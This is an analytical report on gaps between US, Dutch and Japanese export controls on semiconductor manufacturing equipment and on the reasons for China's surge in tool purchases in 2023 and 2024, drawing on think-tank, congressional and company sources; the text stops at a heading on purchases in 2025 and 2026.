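# Gaps in Dutch and Japanese chip-equipment export controls and China's tool buying, 2023 to 2024

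## Chipmaking tools and the three countries' export controls

Chipmaking tools, also called semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME), are the machines that turn blank silicon wafers into computer chips. The factories that use them are called fabs. Companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make most of the world's supply of these tools. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the more advanced tools to China, and during 2023 the Netherlands and Japan introduced narrower rules. China's spending with the five largest toolmakers still rose, to about $38 billion in 2024. Analysts and legislators disagree about how much of that rise resulted from the gaps between the three sets of rules.

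Gregory C. Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compiled the toolmakers' revenue figures in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024). He attributed the revenue growth mainly to Chinese firms buying early because they expected controls to tighten. His only comment on the allied rules was that they "did not entirely align" with the American ones.

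### What a fab buys

Making a chip takes more than a hundred different machines, according to a 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigated the five largest toolmakers. The wafer goes through the same few steps many times. One machine deposits a thin film. Another coats the film with resist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine then shines light through a patterned plate to print the circuit in the resist. A developer removes part of the resist, and an etching machine cuts away the film that is no longer covered. Between steps, other machines clean the wafer and check it for defects.

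| Type of tool | Main makers |
|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), with about 83% of the market; Canon and Nikon (Japan) sell mostly for older chips |
| Deposition | Applied Materials and Lam Research (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
| Coating and developing | Tokyo Electron |
| Inspection and process control | KLA (United States), with competition from Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron |

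ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together hold an estimated 80 to 85% of the market for chipmaking tools. They also train their customers' staff, supply spare parts and repair the tools. A fab that loses this help cannot keep its production lines competitive, which is why governments restrict services as well as sales.

### Nodes, and why immersion machines matter

A node is a generation of chip technology, named by a length in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). A smaller number means smaller transistors, more of them on each chip, and less power for the same computing. American rules count logic chips, which process data, as advanced at 16/14 nm and below. According to the Select Committee, the line is there because chipmakers switched at that level to FinFETs (transistors with a more complex, non-planar shape), China has little capacity at that level, and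 AI processors need it. For memory, the October 2022 rules set the thresholds at 18 nm or below for DRAM (short-term memory) and 128 layers or more for NAND (storage).

Older generations are called legacy chips. Most of the world's logic capacity is still for these chips, because cars, appliances and weapons generally do not need newer ones. The Select Committee divides them further, calling logic chips above 16/14 nm and up to 40 nm "foundational" and only those above 40 nm "legacy."

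Lithography machines differ mainly in the light they use. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes them. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are less advanced. In CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (2023), Allen and Emily Benson rank three types of DUV machine from most to least advanced: argon fluoride immersion, argon fluoride dry, and krypton fluoride. Both argon fluoride types use 193 nm light, but immersion machines can print finer lines because they have a layer of water between the lens and the wafer.

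A fab without EUV can go further still by multiple patterning, which splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them one after another on the same layer. Each pass takes time and must line up precisely with the one before, so the machine's alignment accuracy, known as overlay, becomes critical. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, could not buy EUV machines, yet by 2023 it was producing chips at least as advanced as 7 nm for the electronics company Huawei. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan deny China immersion machines as well as EUV. China depended on imports for immersion machines because its leading lithography firm, SMEE, markets only dry argon fluoride and krypton fluoride systems. Allen and Benson judged these more than fifteen years behind Dutch and Japanese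 ones.

### Four kinds of control

Allen and Isaac Goldston's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (2025) sorts the American restrictions into four kinds. One kind, the list-based control, requires a licence for a specified item. In October 2022, for example, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created entry 3B090 for 11 types of tool that fabs use only for advanced chips.

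An end-user control applies to a named buyer. The United States uses the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Huawei and the memory maker YMTC are both on it.

An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item. It matters most for node-agnostic tools, which can be used for both legacy and advanced chips. Under the October 2022 rules, as Allen and Benson explain them, this control required an American firm to get a licence to sell such a tool to a SMIC fab making 14 nm chips, but not to one making 28 nm chips. BIS would presume against granting the licence.

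A services control applies to work such as installation, repair or advice, even when the item itself is not controlled. Since October 2022, an American engineer has needed a licence to service a foreign-made machine in a Chinese fab that produces advanced chips.

The United States also has the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), which extends its export controls to certain goods made abroad. The rule applies to goods that are the direct product of US technology or software, or that are made with equipment that is itself such a product. A deposition tool assembled in Malaysia to an American design can therefore need a US licence to be shipped to China, even though it never enters the United States.

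How strict the export controls are depends on how officials review licence applications. A "presumption of denial" is in practice a ban, while an exporter whose application is reviewed case by case may well get a licence.

### From the EUV refusal to the American rules of October 2022

The first of these restrictions on tools came in July 2019, when the US government persuaded the Dutch government to cancel the licence for an EUV machine bound for SMIC, according to Reuters reporting that Allen cites. The Netherlands has not allowed any EUV scanners to go to China since. In December 2020 the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List, but the ban covered only items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below. BIS continued to license sales of other tools to SMIC, under what the Select Committee calls a permissive policy.

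On 7 October 2022 the United States greatly expanded its export controls. It moved the threshold from 10 nm to 16/14 nm, required licences to export a new list of advanced tools anywhere in China, and added end-use and services controls on advanced production. BIS treated foreign-owned fabs in China more leniently, promising them case-by-case review and soon giving Taiwanese and South Korean companies one-year authorisations to keep buying tools.

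The United States imposed its controls alone, but could not have sustained them alone for long. American firms dominated deposition, etching and process control, but Dutch and Japanese firms had held more than 99% of the world market for lithography scanners and steppers in 2019, so the United States could not block sales of immersion machines without those two countries. Allied companies might also develop replacements for the tools that American companies could no longer sell, a practice known as backfilling. Such products had looked unattractive while they had to compete with American ones, but sales in a Chinese market closed to American rivals might cover the cost of the research. Allen and Benson thought China would need decades to replace the missing equipment by itself, but perhaps a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. They show no calculation for either figure, though the commercial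 incentive they describe is plausible. One US official told Reuters in October 2022 that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

### The allied rules

In late January 2023, news reports said that the three governments had reached a deal. None of them published a text, and some officials told CSIS that they preferred to call it an "understanding". Japan had considerable sales at stake. At a METI press conference on 14 February, a reporter pointed out to the trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, that China had accounted for 33% of Japanese toolmakers' overseas sales in fiscal 2021.

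Countries ordinarily agreed such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states with a common list of civilian goods that have military uses. Its members add items only by consensus, usually once a year, and Allen and Goldston say a new entry can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. Its founding document also rules out measures "directed against any state or group of states". On 8 March 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament in a letter published as *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023) ("Arms export policy") that the government would submit proposals to Wassenaar, but that the chance of consensus was small and Russia, a member, could block them. She wrote that the government would meanwhile draw up a national list.

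Neither the Netherlands nor Japan needed a new act of parliament to impose its controls. The Dutch used Article 9 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation, which lets a member state require licences for goods outside the common EU list for reasons of public security or human rights. Allen and Benson had expected them to use Article 4, which, unlike Article 9, requires a link to weapons of mass destruction or missiles. Japan relied on its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which requires licences for exports of controlled goods (Article 48) and technology (Article 25). Lower-level orders set out which items count. As Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang (2023) explain in *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) had only to amend one of its own ordinances.

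Schreinemacher's letter announced controls on the most advanced immersion lithography and on some deposition tools. ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), issued the same day, confirmed that the company would need licences to ship its most advanced immersion systems. METI followed on 31 March with a draft list of 23 items. *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary of the draft amendment by CISTEC, a non-governmental body that supports Japan's export control system, counts 11 items for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. Japan's list went further than the US controls in places, as ten of the 11 deposition items were absent from the American entry 3B090 at the time.

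METI issued the final rules on 23 May 2023, and they took effect on 23 July, according to the introduction to CSIS's translation, *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The rules apply to every destination. Exporters can use simplified bulk licences for 42 countries and territories, including Taiwan and Singapore. For about 160 others, including China, they generally need an individual licence, although Nakagawa and colleagues note that a bulk licence is possible for sales to an established customer. Nishimura denied that Japan was following the American rules or targeting any one country, and said that exports without a risk of military use could continue.

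The Dutch order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), appeared in the official gazette on 30 June and came into force on 1 September 2023. It too is a licence requirement for listed items. The government's announcement, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), describes the policy as "country-neutral". Besides three kinds of deposition equipment and the protective films used in EUV lithography, the order covers DUV machines that pass two tests. The first concerns the smallest feature the machine can print, which must be 45 nm or less by this formula:

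smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and in air it cannot exceed 1. A dry machine using 193 nm light therefore has a calculated minimum feature size of 48 nm or more, so the rule does not cover it. An immersion machine with an aperture of at least 1.07 meets the first test. The second test, an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, limited the Dutch requirement to the more precise immersion models. Officials expected 24 licence applications at the start and about 20 a year after that.

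In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to many more chips and tools. The Netherlands widened its rule the following year with a second order, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), which added immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. Officials forecast nine applications for these machines at first and five a year after that. Schreinemacher's successor, Reinette Klever, cited security risks that had grown with the technology. The government announced in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that officials would still decide case by case, "so this is not an export ban".

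The 2024 order also gave buyers less notice. It was published on 6 September and took effect the next day. In 2023, buyers had nearly four months between Japan's announcement and its rules taking effect, and nearly six months for the Dutch rules.

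## Where the Dutch and Japanese rules were weaker

The long notice in 2023 gave Chinese fabs time to buy tools before their suppliers needed licences. According to a *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data cited by Allen and Goldston, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking tools in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most came from the Netherlands and Japan. Allen and Goldston call this stockpiling, although customs totals do not show which purchases fabs hurried and which they would have made anyway. The United States gave less warning when it tightened its own rules that October. The changes took effect after 30 days, according to ASML's *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023).

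### What Dutch licences still allowed in late 2023

The Dutch licence requirement began on 1 September 2023, but officials granted ASML licences from that day, which gave its customers in China four more months to receive machines. ASML told China Daily that it could keep shipping the NXT:2000i and later immersion machines to China until the end of the year, as Ma (2023) reported in *ASML to ship advanced chip tools to China till year-end*. The company also said its customers knew that licences for domestic Chinese buyers were unlikely from 1 January 2024.

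The Dutch government then revoked part of a licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of customers in China, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). ASML said only that this had happened "recently" and did not give the number of machines. The machines cost €80 million to €90 million each, and Bloomberg reported that the US government had pressed for the withdrawal, according to DutchNews' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024). Chinese fabs could receive all three restricted models from September, and the late withdrawal stopped only some deliveries of the two newest.

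The Dutch decided each licence application on its merits, whereas American officials refused licences for advanced production by default. Japan did not refuse by default either, according to a July 2023 Reuters report cited by Allen and Goldston. For ASML's newest machines, the difference lasted only months, since Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero in 2024. Allen and Goldston give no figures for the licences Japan granted, so it is harder to tell how much Japan's leniency mattered.

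### The NXT:1980i

The 2023 Dutch list covered ASML's DUV machines from the NXT:2000i onward. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) confirmed that its other DUV machines needed no Dutch licence. The list did not cover the NXT:1980i, the next model down, because it aligns layers slightly less precisely than the 1.50 nm overlay limit.

In October 2023 the United States set its own limit at 2.4 nm, which did cover the NXT:1980i. It also claimed authority over lithography machines with any American content, down from a threshold of 25%, as Douglas Fuller of Copenhagen Business School explains in *Tech War or Phony War?* (2023). But the new requirement applied only to shipments to a limited number of advanced fabs, such as SMIC South, which makes 7 nm chips. Any other Chinese fab could buy an NXT:1980i without a Dutch or American licence.

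Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, according to the Select Committee on the CCP, which does not publish the number of machines. The Committee argues that SMIC and others can use them to make 7 nm chips, though apparently with much lower efficiency and yield. ASML told the Committee that such work would also need advanced deposition and etching tools, and that the yield "would likely be economically unjustifiable". The restricted models can reach 5 nm and in some cases 3 nm.

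The orders show that Chinese fabs bought the NXT:1980i, the best immersion machine still available to them, but not what they made with it. The machine is also useful for 28 nm chips, and the buyers were ostensibly fabs making older generations. The Committee says that some buyers could be diverting machines to advanced production, but does not estimate how many.

The second Dutch order, in September 2024, extended Dutch licensing to ASML's NXT:1980i and the older NXT:1970i. Dutch licences replaced American ones for these machines, and ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) called this a "technical change" with no expected effect on its finances. The Dutch rule was formally broader because it covered every Chinese buyer, but ASML evidently did not expect many more refusals. In December 2025, *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip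 Production* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, still described the less advanced immersion machines as banned only for specific Chinese entities.

The American list was not always stricter. In its October 2022 rule, the United States calculated smallest feature size with the same kind of formula the Dutch later adopted, but with a constant of 0.35 instead of 0.25. As Fuller points out, this gave immersion machines a calculated minimum of 50 nm, above the 45 nm threshold, although they could print 38 nm features. The item list therefore covered no immersion machines until the United States revised it a year later.

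The same revision loosened another part of the American rules. To match Japan's wording, officials changed the description of some tools from "capable of" advanced production to "designed for" it. A company could then argue that a tool able to make advanced chips was exempt because it had not designed the tool for that purpose. Fuller takes Japan's strong exports after July 2023 as a sign that this kind of wording left gaps in the controls, but exports could also have been strong because Chinese fabs mainly wanted tools for older chips.

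### Sales to named buyers

In February 2023, before either ally had published its rules, the former Commerce Department official Kevin Wolf told a Senate committee that the reported deal would not include end-user controls like the Entity List, services controls on advanced chipmaking, or controls on supplying China's own toolmakers. Japanese and Dutch companies could therefore still sell China "items and services that U.S. competitor companies cannot", he said in *Testimony before the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2023), in a passage that Allen and Goldston quote. The rules that Japan and the Netherlands later published included none of these controls.

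The Netherlands has no equivalent of the Entity List. EU members can restrict trade with a named company only through sanctions, which need unanimous agreement. Japan's list of foreign end users covers only those involved in weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Allen and Goldston found that no ally had put American-style end-user controls on Chinese chip firms, "at least not publicly".

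The Select Committee, however, reports that the Netherlands and Japan restrict some specified ASML and Tokyo Electron tools "on an end-user basis", but it does not name the legal instrument. The most likely explanation is that the two reports describe different kinds of restriction. Once a tool needs a licence, officials can approve one Chinese buyer and refuse another without publishing a list of banned companies. Schreinemacher said in April 2023 that her officials considered the end user in each application. CSIS was looking for public controls on named firms, while the Committee had also corresponded privately with both countries' ambassadors. Both agree that no ally bans all tool sales by its companies to the firms on the American lists.

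The Committee's report, published in October 2025, has the best figures on these sales. Over 11 months, its staff collected data from the five largest toolmakers for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025, and took the companies' figures as accurate. In the report, a "restricted entity" is a Chinese company on at least one of three lists, or a known affiliate of such a company. The lists are the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits American investment, and a Defense Department list of Chinese military companies. Only the Entity List requires export licences. The Committee stresses that it did not look for illegal activity and does not allege that any toolmaker broke American, Dutch or Japanese law.

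In fiscal 2024 the three American companies together sold $786 million of tools to entities that were already restricted at the time of sale. Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion to such buyers, and ASML sold $2.98 billion. Tokyo Electron's figure is a better guide to the business that American firms lost, because it sells many of the same kinds of tools. ASML's figure does not measure that loss, because none of the American firms competes with it in lithography.

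Another comparison in the report suggests that foreign companies did not simply have more of these customers to begin with. The American companies Lam and KLA together made 20% of their 2024 worldwide revenue from firms that were restricted by February 2025, including those restricted only after the sale. The share for ASML and Tokyo Electron was 19%. Firms already restricted when they bought accounted for only 2% of revenue at Lam and KLA, but 9% at ASML and Tokyo Electron.

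The trend over time is less certain. The report's main text gives a 56% fall in American sales to already restricted entities between 2022 and 2024, but a note gives a 16% rise. These sales fell from 3.4% to 1.5% of worldwide revenue, which is consistent with the main text. The American total is also approximate because Applied Materials counted sales differently from the others. It included sales to firms listed by November 2024, regardless of when the sales took place, and left out affiliates. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined sales to already restricted entities more than tripled over the same period.

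### Repairs, parts and goods made abroad

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted services as well as goods. Its existing rules already covered helping to make weapons of mass destruction, and it decided that supporting advanced chipmaking in China "could involve" such help. The Netherlands and Japan also control services connected with these weapons, but they do not count support for chipmaking among those services. A Japanese engineer could therefore repair an etching machine at a 7 nm fab in China where an American could not.

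Spare parts are goods, so governments have more control over them. Allen and Goldston mention an allegation that the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to service its machines in China and supply parts for them. But CNAS found that ASML was still servicing machines there in late 2025, despite American pressure on the Dutch to stop it. Both could be true if the refusal covered only some machines or parts. Servicing matters because, as one expert told CNAS, ASML's machines need the company's maintenance about every six months. Some of ASML's parts also fall under American law. In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied for US licences to send items to SiEn and SwaySure, two chipmakers that the Select Committee links to Huawei, and to its own repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had approved none of these applications when the Committee saw them.

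The United States also restricts what its companies can sell to Chinese firms that make chipmaking tools. The Netherlands and Japan had no matching rule, so their suppliers could sell these firms any component not on their own country's control list. These sales could matter in the long run because toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other firms. Germany posed a similar problem. In 2024 US officials asked it to stop Carl Zeiss, ASML's sole lens supplier, from shipping optical components to China, and Bloomberg reported that the German government was reluctant.

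The Dutch and Japanese controls also did not cover tools that the two countries' companies made abroad. Baker McKenzie's *The Netherlands to introduce supplemental export controls for advanced semiconductor production equipment* (2023) explains that the Dutch requirement covers exports from the Netherlands to places outside the EU. Neither ally has an equivalent of the American FDPR, so a Dutch or Japanese company could make a listed tool at a foreign subsidiary and sell it to China from there. After Japan restricted exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms moved production to their Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. They give no example of a toolmaker doing the same to avoid the 2023 rules.

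### Two fabs in early 2024

Suppose two Chinese fabs are buying equipment in early 2024. One is on the Entity List and makes 7 nm logic chips, while the other is unlisted and makes 28 nm chips. Each wants an NXT:1980i, an etching machine and a repair contract. The etching machine is a type that can be used across process nodes and is on neither the American nor the Japanese export-control list. Tokyo Electron's version is made in Japan with little American content.

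| Purchase | Listed fab, 7 nm | Unlisted fab, 28 nm |
|---|---|---|
| NXT:1980i from ASML | US licence needed, but no Dutch one | No licence needed |
| Etching machine from Lam Research | US licence needed, with a presumption of denial | No licence needed |
| Etching machine from Tokyo Electron | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Repairs by American engineers | US licence needed | No licence needed |
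| Repairs by Dutch or Japanese engineers | No licence for the work, though some parts may need one | No licence for the work |

The listed fab can replace the American etching machine and engineers with ones from allied countries, but it cannot easily get the NXT:1980i, because the United States controls the sale of that Dutch machine. The unlisted fab can buy everything, and could then pass equipment on to the listed one or start making more advanced chips itself. No government could prevent this at the point of sale without requiring licences for the whole of China.

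### Gaps in the American rules

American companies often got licences to sell to listed firms. The Select Committee obtained records of applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates from two toolmakers it does not name.

| Outcome | First toolmaker, January 2021 to December 2024 | Second toolmaker, January 2021 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 110 | 39 |
| Denied | 22 | 5 |
| Returned without action | 32 | 13 |
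| Still pending | 32 | 9 |
| Total | 196 | 66 |

BIS approved more than 80% of the applications that it either approved or denied. The Committee thinks these licences were very likely not for advanced tools, though the records do not list the items. Some licences also date from before BIS tightened the rules in October 2022.

Fuller is harsher, and calls SMIC's 7 nm chip for Huawei "a direct result of loose licensing". Fuller says that SMIC's orders for its older fabs included tools that only its advanced Shanghai fab could plausibly use, and that vendors that were probably SMIC subsidiaries bought spare parts. Part of this account rests on an interview with one unnamed source close to American toolmakers, which is weaker evidence than the Committee's records. The two accounts are still compatible, because a licence for an older fab would look harmless in those records even if the tool later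 moved to Shanghai.

The Entity List also covers only companies that officials have already identified. Entities that were restricted when they bought accounted for 29% of Lam's revenue from China in 2023 but only 7% in 2024. The share from all entities restricted by February 2025 rose from 39% to 59%, or from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The difference between these shares suggests that the portion from firms restricted only after they bought rose from about 10% to about 52%.

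The Committee suggests that Lam "may have shifted" sales to substitutes for its restricted customers. SwaySure, SiEn and Pengxinxu, another firm the Committee links to Huawei, joined the Entity List only in December 2024. But the February 2025 group also includes CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, which was not on the Entity List and was hardly a new substitute. CXMT bought from four of the five toolmakers, and the Committee does not say whether Lam was one of them. The figures therefore show that the listings came too late to affect many of Lam's sales, but they do not show that Lam redirected its business to avoid the rules.

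### Legal power and willingness

The Netherlands and Japan clearly had the power to close some of these gaps earlier. In 2024 the Netherlands added the NXT:1980i to its controls with one day's notice, under the same EU provision it had used in 2023. It could have controlled the tool in 2023 with equally short notice, and it could have refused ASML's licences that September. Japan could also have added more tools to its list before it did so in January 2025.

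Other gaps had more to do with the law. Neither country could apply its rules to foreign-made goods as the United States does, and the Netherlands could not simply copy the Entity List. Officials could still have refused particular buyers if more tools had been on the national list. To control services, the United States had relied on a new interpretation of an old power. The Dutch or Japanese government could have tried something similar, though its courts might not have accepted it.

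Allen and Goldston conclude that a lack of legal authority cannot fully explain the allies' reluctance. They leave open whether poor American diplomacy or a lack of political will explains the rest. There is some evidence for both. Clete Willems, a trade lawyer, told a House committee in February 2023 that the United States should have coordinated its October 2022 rules better with its allies. Dutch and Japanese companies had responded to those rules with statements suggesting they would gain business in China, according to WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*. China also put pressure on the Dutch, and its ambassador warned that their growing alignment with Washington would "not be without consequences".

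The United States could override its allies' weaker rules but chose not to do so fully. In December 2024 it extended the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to a broad range of foreign-made tools, including those that Dutch and Japanese subsidiaries made in places such as Malaysia and South Korea, but it exempted exports from 33 countries, among them the Netherlands and Japan.

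## How much China bought, and why

Customs records, the toolmakers' accounts and machine counts all show that China's purchases surged after 2022, but they measure different things, and none records why a fab placed an order.

### Customs records, revenue and machine counts

Customs records are the best guide to when China bought tools. In June and July 2023, as the allied licence requirements approached, China's chip-equipment imports were 72% higher than a year earlier. The records are less useful for identifying the sellers, because they classify a tool by where it came from, and American toolmakers now send much of their equipment to China from factories in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* estimates that the three largest American firms sold China about 1.1 times as much equipment as the United States exported there in 2016, and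 3.1 times as much in 2024.

ASML's own results provide a check on the customs data for the Netherlands. The market research firm TrendForce reported that China's share of ASML's sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 24% in the second and 46% in the third. The third quarter included the last two months before ASML needed Dutch licences for its most advanced immersion machines.

Company revenue gives the best total for China's purchases. The five largest toolmakers sold $38 billion of tools and services to fabs in China in fiscal 2024, according to the Select Committee on the CCP. That was 66% more than in fiscal 2022 and 39% of their worldwide revenue. The total leaves out smaller foreign suppliers and China's own toolmakers, which provided between 10% and 15% of the equipment that fabs in China bought in 2023. It also combines different fiscal years, most of which ended before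 December 2024.

The Committee's percentages also allow a rough estimate of sales outside China. Sales to China were about $23 billion in 2022 ($38 billion divided by 1.66). China's share of revenue rose by 56% over the two years to reach 39%, so it must have been about 25% in 2022 (39% divided by 1.56).

| Approximate sales, billions of dollars | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
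| China | 22.9 | 38.0 | +15.1 |
| Everywhere else | 68.7 | 59.4 | −9.2 |
| Total | 91.6 | 97.4 | +5.9 |

The Committee rounded its percentages, so the estimates could be off by about a billion dollars, but sales outside China clearly fell. If they had stayed at their 2022 level, China's share in 2024 would have been about 36% instead of 39%. Weak demand elsewhere therefore accounts for about three of the 14 percentage points by which China's share rose, and larger Chinese purchases account for the rest.

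Machine counts avoid the effect of price. The Committee gives China's share of the lithography machines that ASML sold, by number:

| Type of machine | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

China accounted for only 36% of ASML's 2024 sales by value, because other customers also bought EUV machines, which cost far more. The Committee does not give the number of machines behind these percentages, and China's share can rise if other customers buy fewer.

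### The case for early buying

Allen's figures cover a longer period, 2016 to 2024, with the last year partly estimated. They show revenue from China, excluding Taiwan, as given in the financial reports of the five toolmakers in the Committee's report and Advantest, a Japanese maker of chip-testing equipment. American, Dutch and Japanese companies increased their revenue faster in China than elsewhere, and the three American companies did so every year.

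American companies faced the strictest rules. If they had lost the Chinese market as a whole because of those rules, their sales there should have lagged behind their sales elsewhere. But revenue totals do not separate restricted tools from unrestricted ones, so large gains in legacy equipment could have hidden losses in advanced equipment.

Allen attributes this growth mainly to early buying. The US government had said since 2022 that it would update its controls every year, which gave fabs a reason to buy before the next update. Huawei had already done something similar with chips, building up several years' supply before the United States closed the gaps in its chip controls. YMTC also acted on the fear of controls before any significant ones applied to it, but it looked for other suppliers rather than stockpiling American tools. Its campaign to remove American suppliers began in 2019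 and occupied more than 800 staff, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Allen cites.

Allen's direct evidence comes from toolmakers' executives. In July 2024, the chief executives of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, told investors that Chinese chipmakers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. Allen infers that many of the tools had not yet been installed. In August, a Lam executive described several years of "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers.

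The data are consistent with early buying being important. In the customs data from mid-2023, purchases rose ahead of the deadlines. Purchases also rose most for the tools that fabs expected to lose, with China's share of immersion machines rising by 44 points between 2022 and 2024, against 28 points for dry machines. Some of the immersion purchases, such as those of the NXT:1980i, also reflect gaps in the rules, because fabs could only buy machines that governments still allowed.

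ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, later rejected part of this explanation. In October 2025, when ASML was forecasting a large fall in Chinese demand, he told reporters that earlier stockpiling was not the cause, because ASML's machines "are actually in a chips factory" (Sterling and Vifflin, 2025, *ASML CFO says decline in China sales not linked with previous stockpiling*, Reuters). His remark is good evidence against large stockpiles of unused lithography machines, since ASML would know where its machines were. But a Chinese company that expected tighter controls could still have bought early by building and equipping a whole fab sooner than it needed one.

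But early buying cannot explain the start of Allen's own data. American firms' revenue was already growing faster in China than elsewhere before April 2018, when US controls on the telecommunications company ZTE first made Chinese leaders seriously worried about their access to American technology. That earlier growth must have had another source of demand.

### Fabs for older chips

The most obvious possible reason for China's tool buying is its expansion of legacy chip production. China had set targets for its chip industry in 2015, and Allen accepts that it would probably have added a great deal of capacity whatever the United States did. Companies in other countries were wary of building legacy fabs because they feared Chinese overcapacity, so toolmakers sold much of their older equipment to China.

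Sales of unrestricted tools rose along with sales of restricted ones, and most of the new capacity was for older chips, as would be expected if this expansion drove the surge. China's share of ASML's dry machines, which the Dutch rules did not cover, rose from 36% to 64%. The Select Committee found that China's capacity for advanced logic chips had grown only a little since 2020, while its market share in older generations was increasing.

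ASML described its sales in the same way. On the company's October 2023 results call, Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, said 10% to 15% of that year's shipments to China were "now excluded". The rest were for older and mid-range chips, and he expected that demand to continue, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Holding N.V. (NASDAQ:ASML) Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). ASML had a commercial interest in presenting its Chinese business as harmless and lasting, but the sales of dry machines support the general picture.

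State money makes it harder to separate legacy expansion from early buying. State-owned firms accounted for 69% of the five toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, and the share of each toolmaker's worldwide revenue that came from such firms more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. A state-owned company can build a legacy fab before the market needs it, partly because it fears that the tools will soon be unavailable, and the tools it buys for that fab are then both legacy expansion and early buying.

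### Orders from before the rules

ASML gave a different reason for its jump in 2023. Dassen said on the October call that most of the machines Chinese customers received that year filled orders from 2022. Over the previous two years, ASML had delivered "significantly less than 50%" of what they ordered because worldwide demand exceeded its supply. When other customers postponed deliveries, ASML sent machines to China instead, according to AllMind's *ASML Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2023). The Dutch technology magazine Bits&Chips (2023) reported that some of the orders dated from before 2022.

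If this account is right, deliveries to China should have risen when demand elsewhere weakened, then fallen back as ASML worked through the old orders. The first part fits well, since China overtook Taiwan as ASML's largest market in the third quarter of 2023, during a slowdown in the chip industry. Taipei Times (2023) mentioned both the slowdown and a rise in Chinese orders ahead of the new controls.

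China still accounted for 47% of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of 2024, according to ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* (2025). ASML may still have been filling old orders that year, but the jump in Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i shows that new demand was important by then.

An order from 2022 could also have been an early purchase, because Chinese chipmakers had already seen the restrictions on EUV machines and on SMIC. Still, the order dates show that most of the machines ASML delivered in 2023 were not bought in a rush after the Dutch announced their rules that March. ASML's old orders don't explain why American and Japanese toolmakers sold more.

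### Allied companies in place of American ones

The gaps in the allied rules could also have shifted business from American companies to their competitors. If that shift had been the main cause of the surge, American sales to China should have stayed flat or fallen while Tokyo Electron's grew.

Lam is an exception to that pattern. Based on the Select Committee's percentages, its revenue from China rose from about $4.4 billion in fiscal 2023 to $6.3 billion in fiscal 2024, an increase of more than 40%, while its sales to the rest of the world fell by roughly $4 billion. Lam competes directly with Tokyo Electron, yet it depended more on China after a year of allied controls than before.

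ASML and Tokyo Electron sold more to the Chinese firms on American lists, which suggests that their tools replaced some American ones. But replacement mainly affects which company makes the sale. When a Chinese fab buys an etching machine from Tokyo Electron because it cannot get one from Lam, China's total spending stays about the same. The gaps in Dutch and Japanese controls added to that total only when a fab would otherwise have gone without a foreign tool.

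### Purchases in 2025 and 2026

Early buying should also lead to a later fall in purchases, because a fab that bought a tool in 2024 would not need to buy it again in 2026. ASML's results are the longest series of figures for testing this.

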